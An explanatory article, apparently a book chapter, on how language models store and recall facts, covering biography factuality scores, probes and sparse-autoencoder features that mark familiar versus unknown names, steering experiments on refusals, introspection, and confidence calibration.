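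The models could combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. Models could also combine two invented facts if both had appeared together in training or in the prompt. This pattern fits the idea that models store some facts twice. Training text probably mentions Python's creator in many contexts, including some that refer to Python indirectly, which could lead a model to store the fact in later layers too. A fact learned only from simple statements during fine-tuning lacks those indirect references, so training doesn't push the model to store it twice.

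Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar weakness in Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), using their invented biographies. Their models could recall a person's attributes perfectly. They then trained the models to use those attributes, for example to say whether someone's birth month was an even or odd number, or which of two people ranked higher on some attribute. The models did poorly on even the simplest tasks unless they wrote the attributes out first. Training them on written-out steps wasn't enough, because they still had to write the steps when answering.

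To say whether Anya Briar Forger, who was born in October, was born in an even month, the model has to get from her name to October and from October to "even". The second step requires only twelve facts, one per month, so a lack of storage can't explain the failure. Timing may not explain it either, because a model trained on varied biographies can already have the birth date in the vector at the person's name. Being able to write down an attribute is evidently not enough for the model to use it in a further step, so a wrong answer to this question is poor evidence that the model doesn't know her birthday.

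## Writing a biography from memory: how stored facts are summarised

When a user asks a model to summarise George Washington's life and pastes in a long article about him, the model has to select and shorten facts that are already in the prompt. If the user gives only his name, the model must recall the facts from its weights and also choose which ones to mention. A typical biography contains several dozen facts, so the model has to recall many of them in a row.

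### From a name to a page of text

Suppose the prompt is "Tell me a bio of George Washington". As in the athlete study, entity enrichment adds many stored attributes to the vector at "Washington". Later tokens can't change this vector, so the model can read from it for every sentence of the bio.

When a model writes a biography, it supplies the relations itself, whereas a question such as "Where was Washington born?" already contains one. Once the model has written "He was educated at", the next words should name a school or college, and attention heads copy whatever the vectors at the name contain about his education. The finished sentence becomes part of the context. It helps the model avoid repeating itself, and later sentences can build on it whether or not it is true. If the name comes up again, the new mention gets its own vector, which can include information from the sentences in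 between.

A model that writes this way doesn't need a complete list of facts before it starts. A model that thinks first can draft one, but it has to recall the items in the same way.

### Counting supported claims

Biographies are rarely all right or all wrong. Even single sentences often mix the two, as 40 per cent of ChatGPT's did when Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, examined its biographies. They therefore split each biography into short claims with one piece of information each, and checked every claim against the English Wikipedia. The score of a biography y is

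f(y) = (claims in y that Wikipedia supports) / (all claims in y)

and a model's score is the average of f over all the biographies it writes. Prompts that the model declines to answer don't count.

For example, Pythia 12B wrote that George Washington was a military man, was the first President of the United States, and was educated at the College of William and Mary. Wikipedia supports two of these three claims, so on their own they would score 67 per cent. The whole biography scored 74 per cent, with 26 of its 35 claims supported.

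The measure gives every claim equal weight, so the wrong college lowers the score as much as a wrong presidency would. It also ignores omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that contains no false claims but leaves out how she returned to the line of succession. *Beyond Precision* (2026) extends the approach to score what a long answer leaves out, with more weight on important facts.

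The automated version of FActScore can also mark a true claim as unsupported because it does not appear on the person's Wikipedia page. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it did so for the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, which appears on the film's page rather than Flaherty's. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked three people with full internet access to judge 786 claims. The automated FActScore agreed with their majority verdict on 70 per cent, while a method that checks Wikipedia first and then searches Google for anything unsupported agreed on 89 per cent.

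### Scores from 2023

Min and colleagues asked three commercial systems of the time for biographies of 183 people and had human annotators check the claims.

| System | Claims per biography | Prompts declined | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 0.5% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 14.2% | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI (with web search) | 40.8 | 9.3% | 71.5% |

ChatGPT's score fell from 80 per cent for the people mentioned most often in training text to 16 per cent for those mentioned least often. All three systems also did worse on claims that came later in a biography.

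PerplexityAI's score looks poor for a system that could have copied from Wikipedia, partly because the score counts claims that annotators labelled irrelevant as failures. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Without the irrelevant claims, its score would have been about 85 per cent, compared with 65 for ChatGPT and 49 for InstructGPT.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also tried using language models as judges. Without any reference text, ChatGPT scored its own biographies at 90.1 per cent, compared with 58.3 from human checkers, and InstructGPT's at 82.1, compared with 42.5. A model that can't recall a fact when writing is evidently also poor at recognising a false version of it. With Wikipedia passages in the prompt, ChatGPT's scores came within about 7 points of the human ones.

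### Newer models

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used the same kind of biography prompt, but the grader was o3, an earlier OpenAI thinking model. It listed the claims in each answer and used a web browser to mark each as true, false or unsure. The table shows the percentage of wrong claims, from two charts published with the card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

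| Model | Errors from memory | Errors with browsing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5, smallest thinking version | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5, fast version | 6.9% | not given |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o | 5.6% | not given |

Newer models have not always done better. OpenAI's o3 came out about a year after GPT-4o but made more than four times as many errors when writing from memory. GPT-5's fast version also did slightly worse than GPT-4o, the model it replaced. Since the charts don't show how many claims each model made or how often it declined to answer, some of these differences may come from longer or more detailed biographies.

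The 42 per cent error rate from 2023 isn't directly comparable with the later 4 per cent, because the older figure counts everything that Wikipedia doesn't support as an error, while o3 could search the whole web. Error rates also depend on which people are chosen. *SeSE* (2025), which checked claims against Wikipedia and included many little-known subjects, reports that 28 per cent of the claims in long answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 and 25 per cent of those by Gemini 3 Flash were false. It tested different models, but the obscure subjects probably explain much of the gap between these rates and the 4 per cent.

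Comparable figures are lacking for later OpenAI models. The hallucinations section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers only cases that users had flagged.

### Predicting accuracy from the name alone

If enrichment collects what the weights contain about a person, the vector at the name should show how much there is. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tested this with a very simple probe called KEEN. They gave a model the text "This document describes George Washington" and took the vectors at the last token of the name from three neighbouring layers, about three-quarters of the way up. After rescaling and averaging them into one vector z, the probe computes

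predicted accuracy = σ(θ · z)

where θ is a list of learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers trained one set of probes to predict the share of questions about a subject that the model would answer correctly, using 3,472 people, films, clubs and other subjects with about five questions each. They trained another set to predict the FActScore of a biography.

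On subjects kept out of the probes' training, their predictions correlated with question accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 in six models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 13B. For biographies, the correlation was 0.77 in Pythia 12B and 0.66 in Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on Llama. Squaring these two correlations shows that the probes accounted for about 59 and 44 per cent of the variation in biography scores. Probes trained only on questions also predicted biography scores, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.62, so the models seem to draw on much the same stored material for short answers and long texts.

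The probe might merely detect fame. Raw Wikipedia page views predicted question accuracy much less well than the probe did, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.32, but they are a crude measure because a few celebrities have enormous numbers of them. When Gottesman and Geva used a capped logarithm of the views instead, the correlation with Vicuna's biography scores rose to 0.65, practically the same as the probe's. The probe did better in all the other comparisons.

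The probe may also partly detect the kind of subject a name refers to. In a version of the probe that uses words instead of raw vectors, "Senator" and "Players" raised the predicted accuracy for Pythia, while fragments such as "imi" and "lys" lowered it. Pythia is in fact more accurate than average about politicians and football clubs. A probe that recognised only these categories would therefore make fairly good predictions without measuring what the model has stored about any individual.

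A fine-tuning experiment is better evidence that the probe responds to stored facts. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 subjects, one at a time. Accuracy on questions about that subject rose by 0.16 on average and the probe's prediction by 0.18, though the probe had not changed. Accuracy on other subjects fell, while the predictions for them stayed roughly constant. For 85 of these other subjects, accuracy had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24. Copying the vectors for the subject's name from a middle layer directly into the second-to-last layer returned accuracy almost to its original level, so the model had kept the facts but its later layers no longer produced them.

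So before the model has written a word, the vector at a name contains a kind of overview, with many attributes, the type of subject, and some indication of how much the model has stored. But it is not a finished summary, and even a single fact may be incomplete there, as Hochman and colleagues' tests on Llama suggest. The probe also gives only one number for each subject. As Gottesman and Geva point out, it might predict that 55 per cent of a model's claims about Napoleon will be true, but not whether the model knows which military academy he attended. To avoid errors, a model would need a separate prediction for each claim.

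### How errors enter

The phrase "He was educated at" makes many colleges more likely, whoever "he" is, an effect that relation heads produce in Pythia. If the weights contain little about the person, the phrase largely determines the answer, and the model names a college that would be plausible for someone of that nationality and profession.

Such an error can also start from a real fact. Washington was chancellor of the College of William and Mary late in life. Pythia may have stored this association and used it for the wrong relation, much as Ravfogel's small transformers output a person's employer when asked for their university.

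Readers can't tell from the quality of the prose whether a biography is accurate. Training text contains many biographies that follow the same conventions, so a model can learn to write a good sentence about someone's education without learning where any particular person studied. InstructGPT wrote a biography for 99.5 per cent of the prompts, including those about people it had learned almost nothing about. A model that hasn't learned where someone studied could move on to another topic, but in the training text a name nearly always follows "He was educated at".

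Longer biographies contain a larger share of errors. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, the share of true claims fell from 94.5 per cent at 100 words to 92.2 at 200 and 90.5 at 500. They tested three possible explanations for the decline.

Early errors had little effect on the accuracy of later claims when researchers tested this with GPT-4o. They changed the opening sentence of each biography, for example by giving Harrison Ford's date of birth as July 14, 1943 instead of July 13, 1942, and let GPT-4o continue. In the next sentence, 91.5 per cent of the claims were true, compared with 92.0 per cent after the correct opening. Over the rest of the biography, accuracy was slightly higher after the false opening (91.2 per cent against 90.8). In unaltered biographies, a false claim made another more likely only immediately afterwards, with a correlation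 of about 0.1.

But very little in a life story depends on the exact birthday. If a biography gives the wrong profession, the model may then invent awards, employers and colleagues to match. There are signs of this in the 2023 data, where annotators labelled about 14 per cent of InstructGPT's claims and 10 per cent of ChatGPT's "irrelevant". The label included claims that depended on an earlier false one, and Min and colleagues found that the two models rarely made irrelevant claims for any other reason. GPT-4o may build on its errors less often, but Zhao and colleagues would need to plant a more consequential error to show it.

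They also ruled out the length of the preceding text as a cause. GPT-4o wrote a section on a person's early life and then 200 words on their career. The career section was about 92 per cent accurate whether the early-life section had 100 words or 400.

The remaining explanation is what they call facts exhaustion, in which the model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to use less certain ones. They compared 400 words on a single topic, such as early life, with 200 words on each of two topics. Covering two topics raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points, as expected if the model runs short of facts on each topic.

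Accuracy declines less gradually with length than the word "exhaustion" suggests. If claims are equally dense throughout and a longer biography adds to a shorter one, accuracy would fall from 94.5 per cent in the first hundred words to about 89.9 per cent in the second hundred (2 × 92.2 − 94.5) and 89.4 per cent in the 300 after that. Most of the drop would then come right after the first hundred words, which usually cover the best-known facts.

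An error added in a longer biography doesn't always mean that the model has run out of facts. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. Its 100-word version gave the correct date, February 2010. The model could produce the correct date but wrote the wrong one in a different sentence, which looks more like a recall failure than a missing fact.

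### When the facts are in the prompt

A model that summarises an article doesn't need to recall anything, but its layers still add stored attributes to every name they process. This causes problems when the article contradicts the stored facts, perhaps because it is newer than the training text. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the simplest example, a prompt that says the capital of France is London and then asks about it.

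Researchers disagree about whether models usually follow a supplied text or what they learned in training when the two conflict. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, writes that models often ignore the text. Yet in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed the text in at least 94 per cent of cases when nothing in the prompt called up their own answer. Earlier work cited in that paper found that even an unrelated passage, such as one about medieval poetry before a question about a film director, made models abandon a learned answer more than 60 per cent of the time.

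Much of this disagreement probably comes from the test materials. Models tend to accept a fluent, coherent passage, but they often reject one in which researchers have swapped one name for another. The subject's fame also matters. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) cites one study in which models followed retrieved text about 60 per cent of the time, and another in which they kept to their stored answer more than 80 per cent of the time for popular subjects. A model is therefore more likely to ignore an article that corrects a well-known fact about Washington than one that corrects a fact about an obscure contemporary.

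Using the logit lens, *CoRect* (2026) finds that a model's early layers reflect the supplied text, but deeper layers move back towards the stored answer. Switching off the attention heads responsible does not reliably prevent this because, according to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), heads that promote the text and heads that promote the stored answer can exchange roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly.

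Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to keep most facts out of the weights. Before training, they replaced the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders such as PERSON184. Each name kept the same placeholder within a document but not across documents, so the model could follow who did what without learning anything lasting about the person. For each such model, they also trained an ordinary one with the same design and underlying text.

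When the models had 1.7 billion weights and were trained on 20 billion tokens of text, the ordinary model answered 33.8 per cent of a set of factual questions from memory, and the model without names answered 3.7 per cent. When the prompt included a text with the answer, the model without names did better, answering 45.6 per cent against 38.9. It was also better at detecting answers that a source text didn't support (80.3 per cent against 70.4). Models trained on 10 billion tokens were tested with retrieved Wikipedia passages. In that test, the model without names answered more questions correctly and declined to answer more often (19 per cent of the time against 11).

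The collapse in recall is less impressive than it looks, because Cohen and colleagues also replaced the names in the test questions, and nobody could say where PERSON184 was born without consulting a text. They report that the overall pattern held when they varied this step. The better use of supplied texts is more interesting, but so far it has been shown only in models with at most 3 billion weights, which the researchers had to fine-tune separately for each test. The tests consisted of questions and fact-checking, so they don't show whether such a model would summarise an article more faithfully.

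## How a model recognises a familiar name: Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answers "Basketball". When the user asks the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it writes that it can't find a record of such a person. In the 2023 tests, InstructGPT wrote a biography of almost anyone. Developers have since trained chat models to decline some questions of this kind, which requires some internal difference between names the model has facts about and names it doesn't.

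Gottesman and Geva used a probe to find such a difference in the vector at a name, but they didn't test whether it affects when the model answers. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that mark known and unknown names, then altered those features to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

### Sorting names by what Gemma can recall

The researchers worked mainly with the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2. They took about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the model for their attributes, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the rest. The labels reflect what the model can recall rather than how famous a name is, although lucky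 guesses and recall failures must have put some names in the wrong group.

They then used sparse autoencoders to find which features were active at the last token of each name, and gave every feature a score:

separation = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

A feature that is active on 90 per cent of known names and 10 per cent of unknown ones scores 0.8. To find features for unknown names, the researchers reversed the subtraction. A feature could score well on players just by detecting famous basketball teams, so they compared features by their lowest score across the four types of name and chose the one with the highest. They also excluded features active on more than 2 per cent of tokens in ordinary text.

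In the smaller Gemma, which has 26 layers, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The best feature for known names is active on Michael Jordan, the film *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The best feature for unknown names is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

As a further check, the researchers tested the models on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The models included Llama 3.1 8B, in which the researchers had found similar features. The table shows how often each feature was active.

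| Feature | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known names | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unknown names | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The features tend to distinguish known names from unknown ones, but in both Gemma models the unknown-name feature missed nearly half of the new songs. The researchers acknowledge that some of the titles may have appeared in the training text.

"Michael Joordan" is also an improbable string of letters, so the features might only measure how predictable the text is. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on web text and found correlations of at most 0.07 between the features' activity and the probability of the token. These low correlations are weaker evidence against that explanation than they seem, because the known-name feature in the smaller Gemma is active on only 0.6 per cent of tokens and so can't correlate strongly with anything measured over all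 of them. If we treat the feature as either on or off, the correlation would be only about 0.08 even if those tokens were a full standard deviation more predictable than the rest, and the measured value was 0.067. The unknown-name feature in the same model had practically no correlation with token probability, so predictability is a less likely explanation there.

### Making Gemma refuse or invent

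To test what the features do, the researchers added a feature's direction to the model's internal vectors, a method called steering:

x_new = x + c d

Here x is the vector at a token, d is the feature's direction and c is the strength. They steered the chat version of Gemma, which Google had trained further on conversations, including some where it should decline to answer. They added the direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message, then counted how many of 100 questions about unknown names the model refused to answer for lack of information.

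Adding the unknown-name direction to the smaller Gemma raised refusals to almost 100 per cent for all four types of name. It also made the model refuse to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in some cases it made the model invent an answer. For example, Gemma declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but with this direction added it made up a fact about him.

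The researchers also changed the model's weights so that no layer could add anything along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence than the steering results because it shows that ordinary refusals depend on this direction. Steering shows only that artificially adding a large amount of it can cause refusals.

The steering vector was about twice as long as the vector it was added to, and the results didn't change smoothly with strength. Without steering, Gemma claimed that Leo Barnhorst, a player it has no facts about, was born in Berlin. At strengths of 200 and 400 it declined to answer, but at 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at 1,100 it associated him with baseball. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama, where the known-name direction didn't reduce refusals at all.

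The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma, which had learned only to predict text and had no training in when to refuse. Their features still control refusals in the chat model. Chat training therefore seems to have linked refusal to a distinction the base model already made between names it has facts about and names it doesn't, rather than teaching that distinction from scratch. A base model can make the distinction without declining to answer. When Haiku receives "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text rather than as a user's question, it continues with "Pickleball".

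### Less attention to unfamiliar names

The features also affect recall. As in Pythia, attention heads in Gemma's later layers copy attributes from the last token of a name to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head in layer 18 promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. Ferrando and colleagues found that such heads pay more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name direction reduced this attention for known names, and steering with the known-name direction increased it for unknown ones.

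The equations for attention show how this can happen. The score that a head at position t gives to an earlier position k is

s_tk = q_t · (K x_k)

where q_t is a vector computed at position t, K is a matrix belonging to the head and x_k is the vector at the name. Leaving aside rescaling, adding c d to x_k changes the score by c q_t · (K d). Suppose that the name originally receives half of the head's attention and that steering lowers its score by 2. The ratio of attention on the name to attention elsewhere then falls by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which leaves the name with only 12 per cent. The head copies far less from the name, whatever attributes its vector contains.

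If this happens in ordinary use, a model could fail to recall a fact it has stored because the name activates the wrong feature. The researchers didn't test for such cases. The attention effect also wasn't equally clear in every model. In the smaller Gemma, the best unknown-name feature lowered attention significantly more than nine out of ten random features did. In the larger Gemma, the best feature had a significantly larger effect than only one of the ten, although the second-best had a significantly larger effect than nine.

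### Refusal as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Anthropic researchers who traced Haiku's steps from Dallas to Austin also drew attribution graphs for the two Michaels. In the Batkin graph, features for sport promote the name of a sport, but "can't answer" features outweigh them and start an apology. The "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active for any question in chat format, which suggests that Haiku refuses by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the refusal, and they also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

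When the name is Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate others for known people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku names the sport. We can summarise the arrangement as

can't answer = max(0, chat format + unfamiliar name − known name)

In a made-up example, the chat format adds 2 to the score, an unfamiliar name adds 1, and Jordan's name subtracts 4. The model refuses a question about Batkin, whose score is 3, but answers one about Jordan, whose negative total counts as 0.

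The researchers then intervened in Haiku in two ways, and both results fit the account. When they activated the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features on the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave answers like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

However, activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan question wasn't enough to make the model refuse, although the corresponding experiment in Gemma did cause refusals. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, so the graph probably leaves out part of the mechanism.

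### A familiar author and the wrong paper

When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the Haiku study, it replied that it could not confidently name one.

Several of the known-name features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. Haiku declined to name a paper when the researchers turned the known-name features down far enough, and it invented one for Batson when they turned them up. So Haiku apparently recognised Karpathy's name, which was enough to prevent a refusal, and then had to produce a title without having a correct one.

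The formula above depends on whether the name is familiar, not on whether the model has the fact the user wants. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the relation comes after the name, so it can't affect the vector at "Jordan". A feature there can indicate that the model has plenty of facts about Jordan, but not that it lacks the one requested later in the prompt. In the Karpathy question, the request for a paper comes before the name, so Haiku could have taken it into account, but the known-name features were still active.

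Lindsey (2026), who also led the Haiku study, draws a similar conclusion from it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He writes that the mechanism for recognising a name appears to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. The attention results in Gemma qualify this, since recognition there affects how much the later heads retrieve. But neither study found that a failed retrieval leads to a refusal.

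Gemma also has a feature that partly predicts whether its answer will be right. Ferrando and colleagues compared right and wrong answers from a chat version of Gemma, looking for features whose activity just before the answer differed between the two. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.73, meaning it correctly ranked a random pair of one right and one wrong answer 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation. But some of the wrong answers were about unknown names, so part of the feature's success may again come from familiarity.

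### Familiarity by degrees

Two preprints by a single author have since tested how well familiarity predicts correct answers. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) used four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion weights and 504 names, a third well known, a third obscure and a third invented. A probe trained on one type of name, such as athletes, usually worked on the other types too, with average AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99.

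Telling right answers about known names from wrong ones was harder. Measures of how widely activity was spread across neurons worked well for familiarity, but they separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the model's uncertainty about its first word did. The preprint concludes that familiarity and reliability are distinct. Yet a trained probe reached 0.93 on right and wrong answers, so the vectors evidently contain some information about reliability too, as Gekhman and colleagues had found with their probe.

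The follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), sorted 1,200 Polish people and cities into ten groups by the number of visits to their Wikipedia pages and added 240 invented names. In the largest Bielik model, which is built for Polish, the familiarity score rose with popularity across the whole range, with a rank correlation of 0.57. In Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 14B, which are not specialised in Polish, the correlation was only about 0.1. Their scores separated real names from invented ones but hardly distinguished famous names from obscure ones.

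Size doesn't explain the difference, as the correlation barely rose between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models (0.08 to 0.11). Training on Polish text seems to matter. PLLuM, another Polish family, includes versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B that were trained further in Polish. The further training raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.36 for Llama and from 0.10 to 0.28 for Mistral NeMo. The names and the network design stayed the same, so the change must come from the training text.

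Qwen3 14B is the clearest case of a model recognising names it knows almost nothing about. A probe separated real Polish names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86, but when the researcher asked the model who or what they were, it gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of 240 real names and never declined to answer. Some of the 0.86 may come from the names' spelling, since a classifier given only their letters reached 0.79.

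Brzezinka also repeated the steering experiment on Gemma 4 12B, the only one of the four largest models that refused any questions. The steering direction was the difference between the average vectors for well-known athletes and for obscure or invented ones. Subtracting it in a single layer raised refusals for well-known athletes from 24 to 100 per cent. Adding it lowered refusals for obscure or invented athletes from 73 per cent to zero, and the model then wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Random directions of the same length produced garbled text.

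The effect is much stronger than that of the known-name feature in Gemma 2, but the test used only 42 athletes in each group, and the same athletes were used to define the direction. The direction may also reflect fame or the form of the names. Familiarity alone does not determine when Gemma 4 refuses. In separate tests without steering, it refused 52 to 64 per cent of the time for real people, depending on their profession, and 3 per cent of the time for cities.

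### Polish, English and Arabic questions

If the signal depends on the name, changing the language of the question should make little difference. Brzezinka trained probes on Polish questions and applied them to English questions about the same names, and vice versa. Across six Bielik and Gemma 4 models, the probes kept 96 to 101 per cent of their original AUROC for separating well-known from invented names. This was an easy test because the names stayed in Polish. On names not seen in training, the probes still kept at least 98 per cent in the Bielik models, but only 74 to 93 per cent in the two Gemma models.

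A replication posted on an online forum without peer review compared English and Arabic in the smaller Gemma 2. The experimenter found 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin, and activated them at twice their normal strength in a sentence about Batkin. The probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4 to 12.5 per cent, which made it the top answer. But many of these features presumably concern Jordan or basketball, so the experiment is weak evidence about recognition in general. Removing them from the Jordan sentence also did about as much damage as removing the same number of random features.

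The Arabic results are more useful as an example than as a measurement. The familiar name made Gemma more confident in a wrong answer. It gave "Dubai" a probability of 31.9 per cent when completing a sentence about the city of the Eiffel Tower, but gave no continuation more than 8.8 per cent when the tower was invented.

### Does this count as self-knowledge?

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the features they found may be a form of self-knowledge, because these features represent what the model itself can recall. There are good reasons to take this seriously, since the researchers labelled names by the model's own answers, the features influence whether it refuses, and the Polish results suggest that such signals depend on a model's own training rather than on a name's general fame. The researchers add that this kind of awareness may be specific to factual recall and doesn't imply other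 kinds.

Lindsey sets a stricter standard for introspection. A model's description of an internal state must be accurate and depend causally on that state. The influence must also be internal, so a model that infers its state by reading what it has already written doesn't qualify. The model must also represent the state as its own before describing it, and not merely turn it into words.

Haiku's refusal about Batkin meets some of these conditions. It is accurate, and the process behind it runs before the model writes anything. The causal condition is the hardest to meet. The refusal meets it if the state in question is familiarity with the name, but may not if the state is possession of the requested fact, because the Karpathy case suggests that the answer can be the same whether or not the model has the fact. Gottesman and Geva found something similar in a fine-tuned Llama, where their probe's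 predictions for some subjects stayed about the same while the model's accuracy on those subjects fell by half.

It is also unclear whether a known-name feature represents "I have facts about this person" or "this is an established name", which would be a judgement about the world. The two usually go together, because a model has usually read more about established names. Lindsey therefore prefers to call such abilities self-modelling or self-knowledge and to reserve "introspection" for access to current internal states. In his experiments on such access, he inserted concepts into Claude Opus 4.1's vectors, and the model detected them only about 20 per cent of the time, even at the best layer and strength.

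He also favours a definition by Song and colleagues, under which introspection must be more reliable than any method available to an outsider that takes no more computation. For factual questions, an outsider could look up how often people visit a Wikipedia page. In Brzezinka's tests, the familiarity score still helped to predict errors in Bielik and Qwen3 after accounting for page visits. But for Vicuna's biographies, Gottesman and Geva's capped count of page views did practically as well as their probe. In both cases, researchers trained a probe to read the model's vectors, which doesn't show that the model can use that information to describe itself.

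When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names. Steering with the features shifted these answers in the expected direction, but only slightly. Gemma's answers are thus a poorer guide to whether it knows a name than its internal features are.

None of these studies tried a more decisive experiment, which would be to erase one fact about a familiar person and leave the others intact. If the model then declined to answer questions about that fact but still answered the rest, its refusals would depend on the fact and not just on the name.

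## Confidence scores and the errors they miss

The most predictive feature in Gemma ranked a right answer above a wrong one 73 per cent of the time. A confidence score can also come from the probability a model gives to its answer, the confidence it states when asked, or how often its answers agree when the same question is repeated many times. A model could decline to answer whenever its score was low. How many errors this prevents, and how many right answers it withholds, depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. A score can be accurate on average without separating them at all.

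### Sixty right answers out of a hundred

Confidence scores are calibrated if each score matches the share of answers with that score that are right. For example, 90 per cent of the answers with a score of 0.9 should be right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it gives every answer a score of 0.6, its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to trust.

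The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. The usual measure is the AUROC, which compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs with the right answer scored higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Here there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. If every answer scores 0.6, all the pairs are tied and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

Suppose another score gives 0.9 to 50 of the answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.3 to the other 50, of which 15 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but the right answer scores higher in 1,575 pairs and ties in 750, so its AUROC is 0.81. If the model gave only the 50 answers that score 0.9, it would make 5 errors instead of 40 but withhold 15 of the 60 right answers.

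A score can also discriminate perfectly and be badly calibrated. For example, it might be 0.02 for every right answer and 0.01 for every wrong one. This is easy to fix by using a sample of marked answers to work out how often answers with each score are right. The same fix can't make the constant score of 0.6 discriminate, because right and wrong answers all get the same value.

Researchers often report the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which is zero for both calibrated scores above. The Brier score also takes discrimination into account. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the constant score has a Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.15 for the other.

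### Asking a model about its own answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), provides the best-known evidence that models can judge their own knowledge. The study used models of up to 52 billion weights, mostly base models. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the letters, even on questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions.

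For open questions, the researchers used a score called P(True). The model writes an answer. The researchers show it the question and its answer, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and take the probability of "(A)" as the score. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to stay close to 50 per cent and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, calibration was reasonably good. Answers that the largest model rated above 50 per cent were much more likely to be right than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size.

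Showing the model several of its own attempts also helped. For example, before judging whether James Monroe was the third president of the United States, it would see a list that included Monroe once and Thomas Jefferson twice. This worked considerably better for short answers than for long ones.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's estimate of the probability that it will answer a question correctly. The model makes this estimate before proposing an answer. The researchers sampled 30 of the model's answers to each of many trivia questions, then added a separate output and fine-tuned the whole model to predict the share that were right. On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864.

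The prediction also changed with information in the prompt, although the training had included no such cases. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model had a P(IK) of 18 per cent. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised this to 78 per cent.

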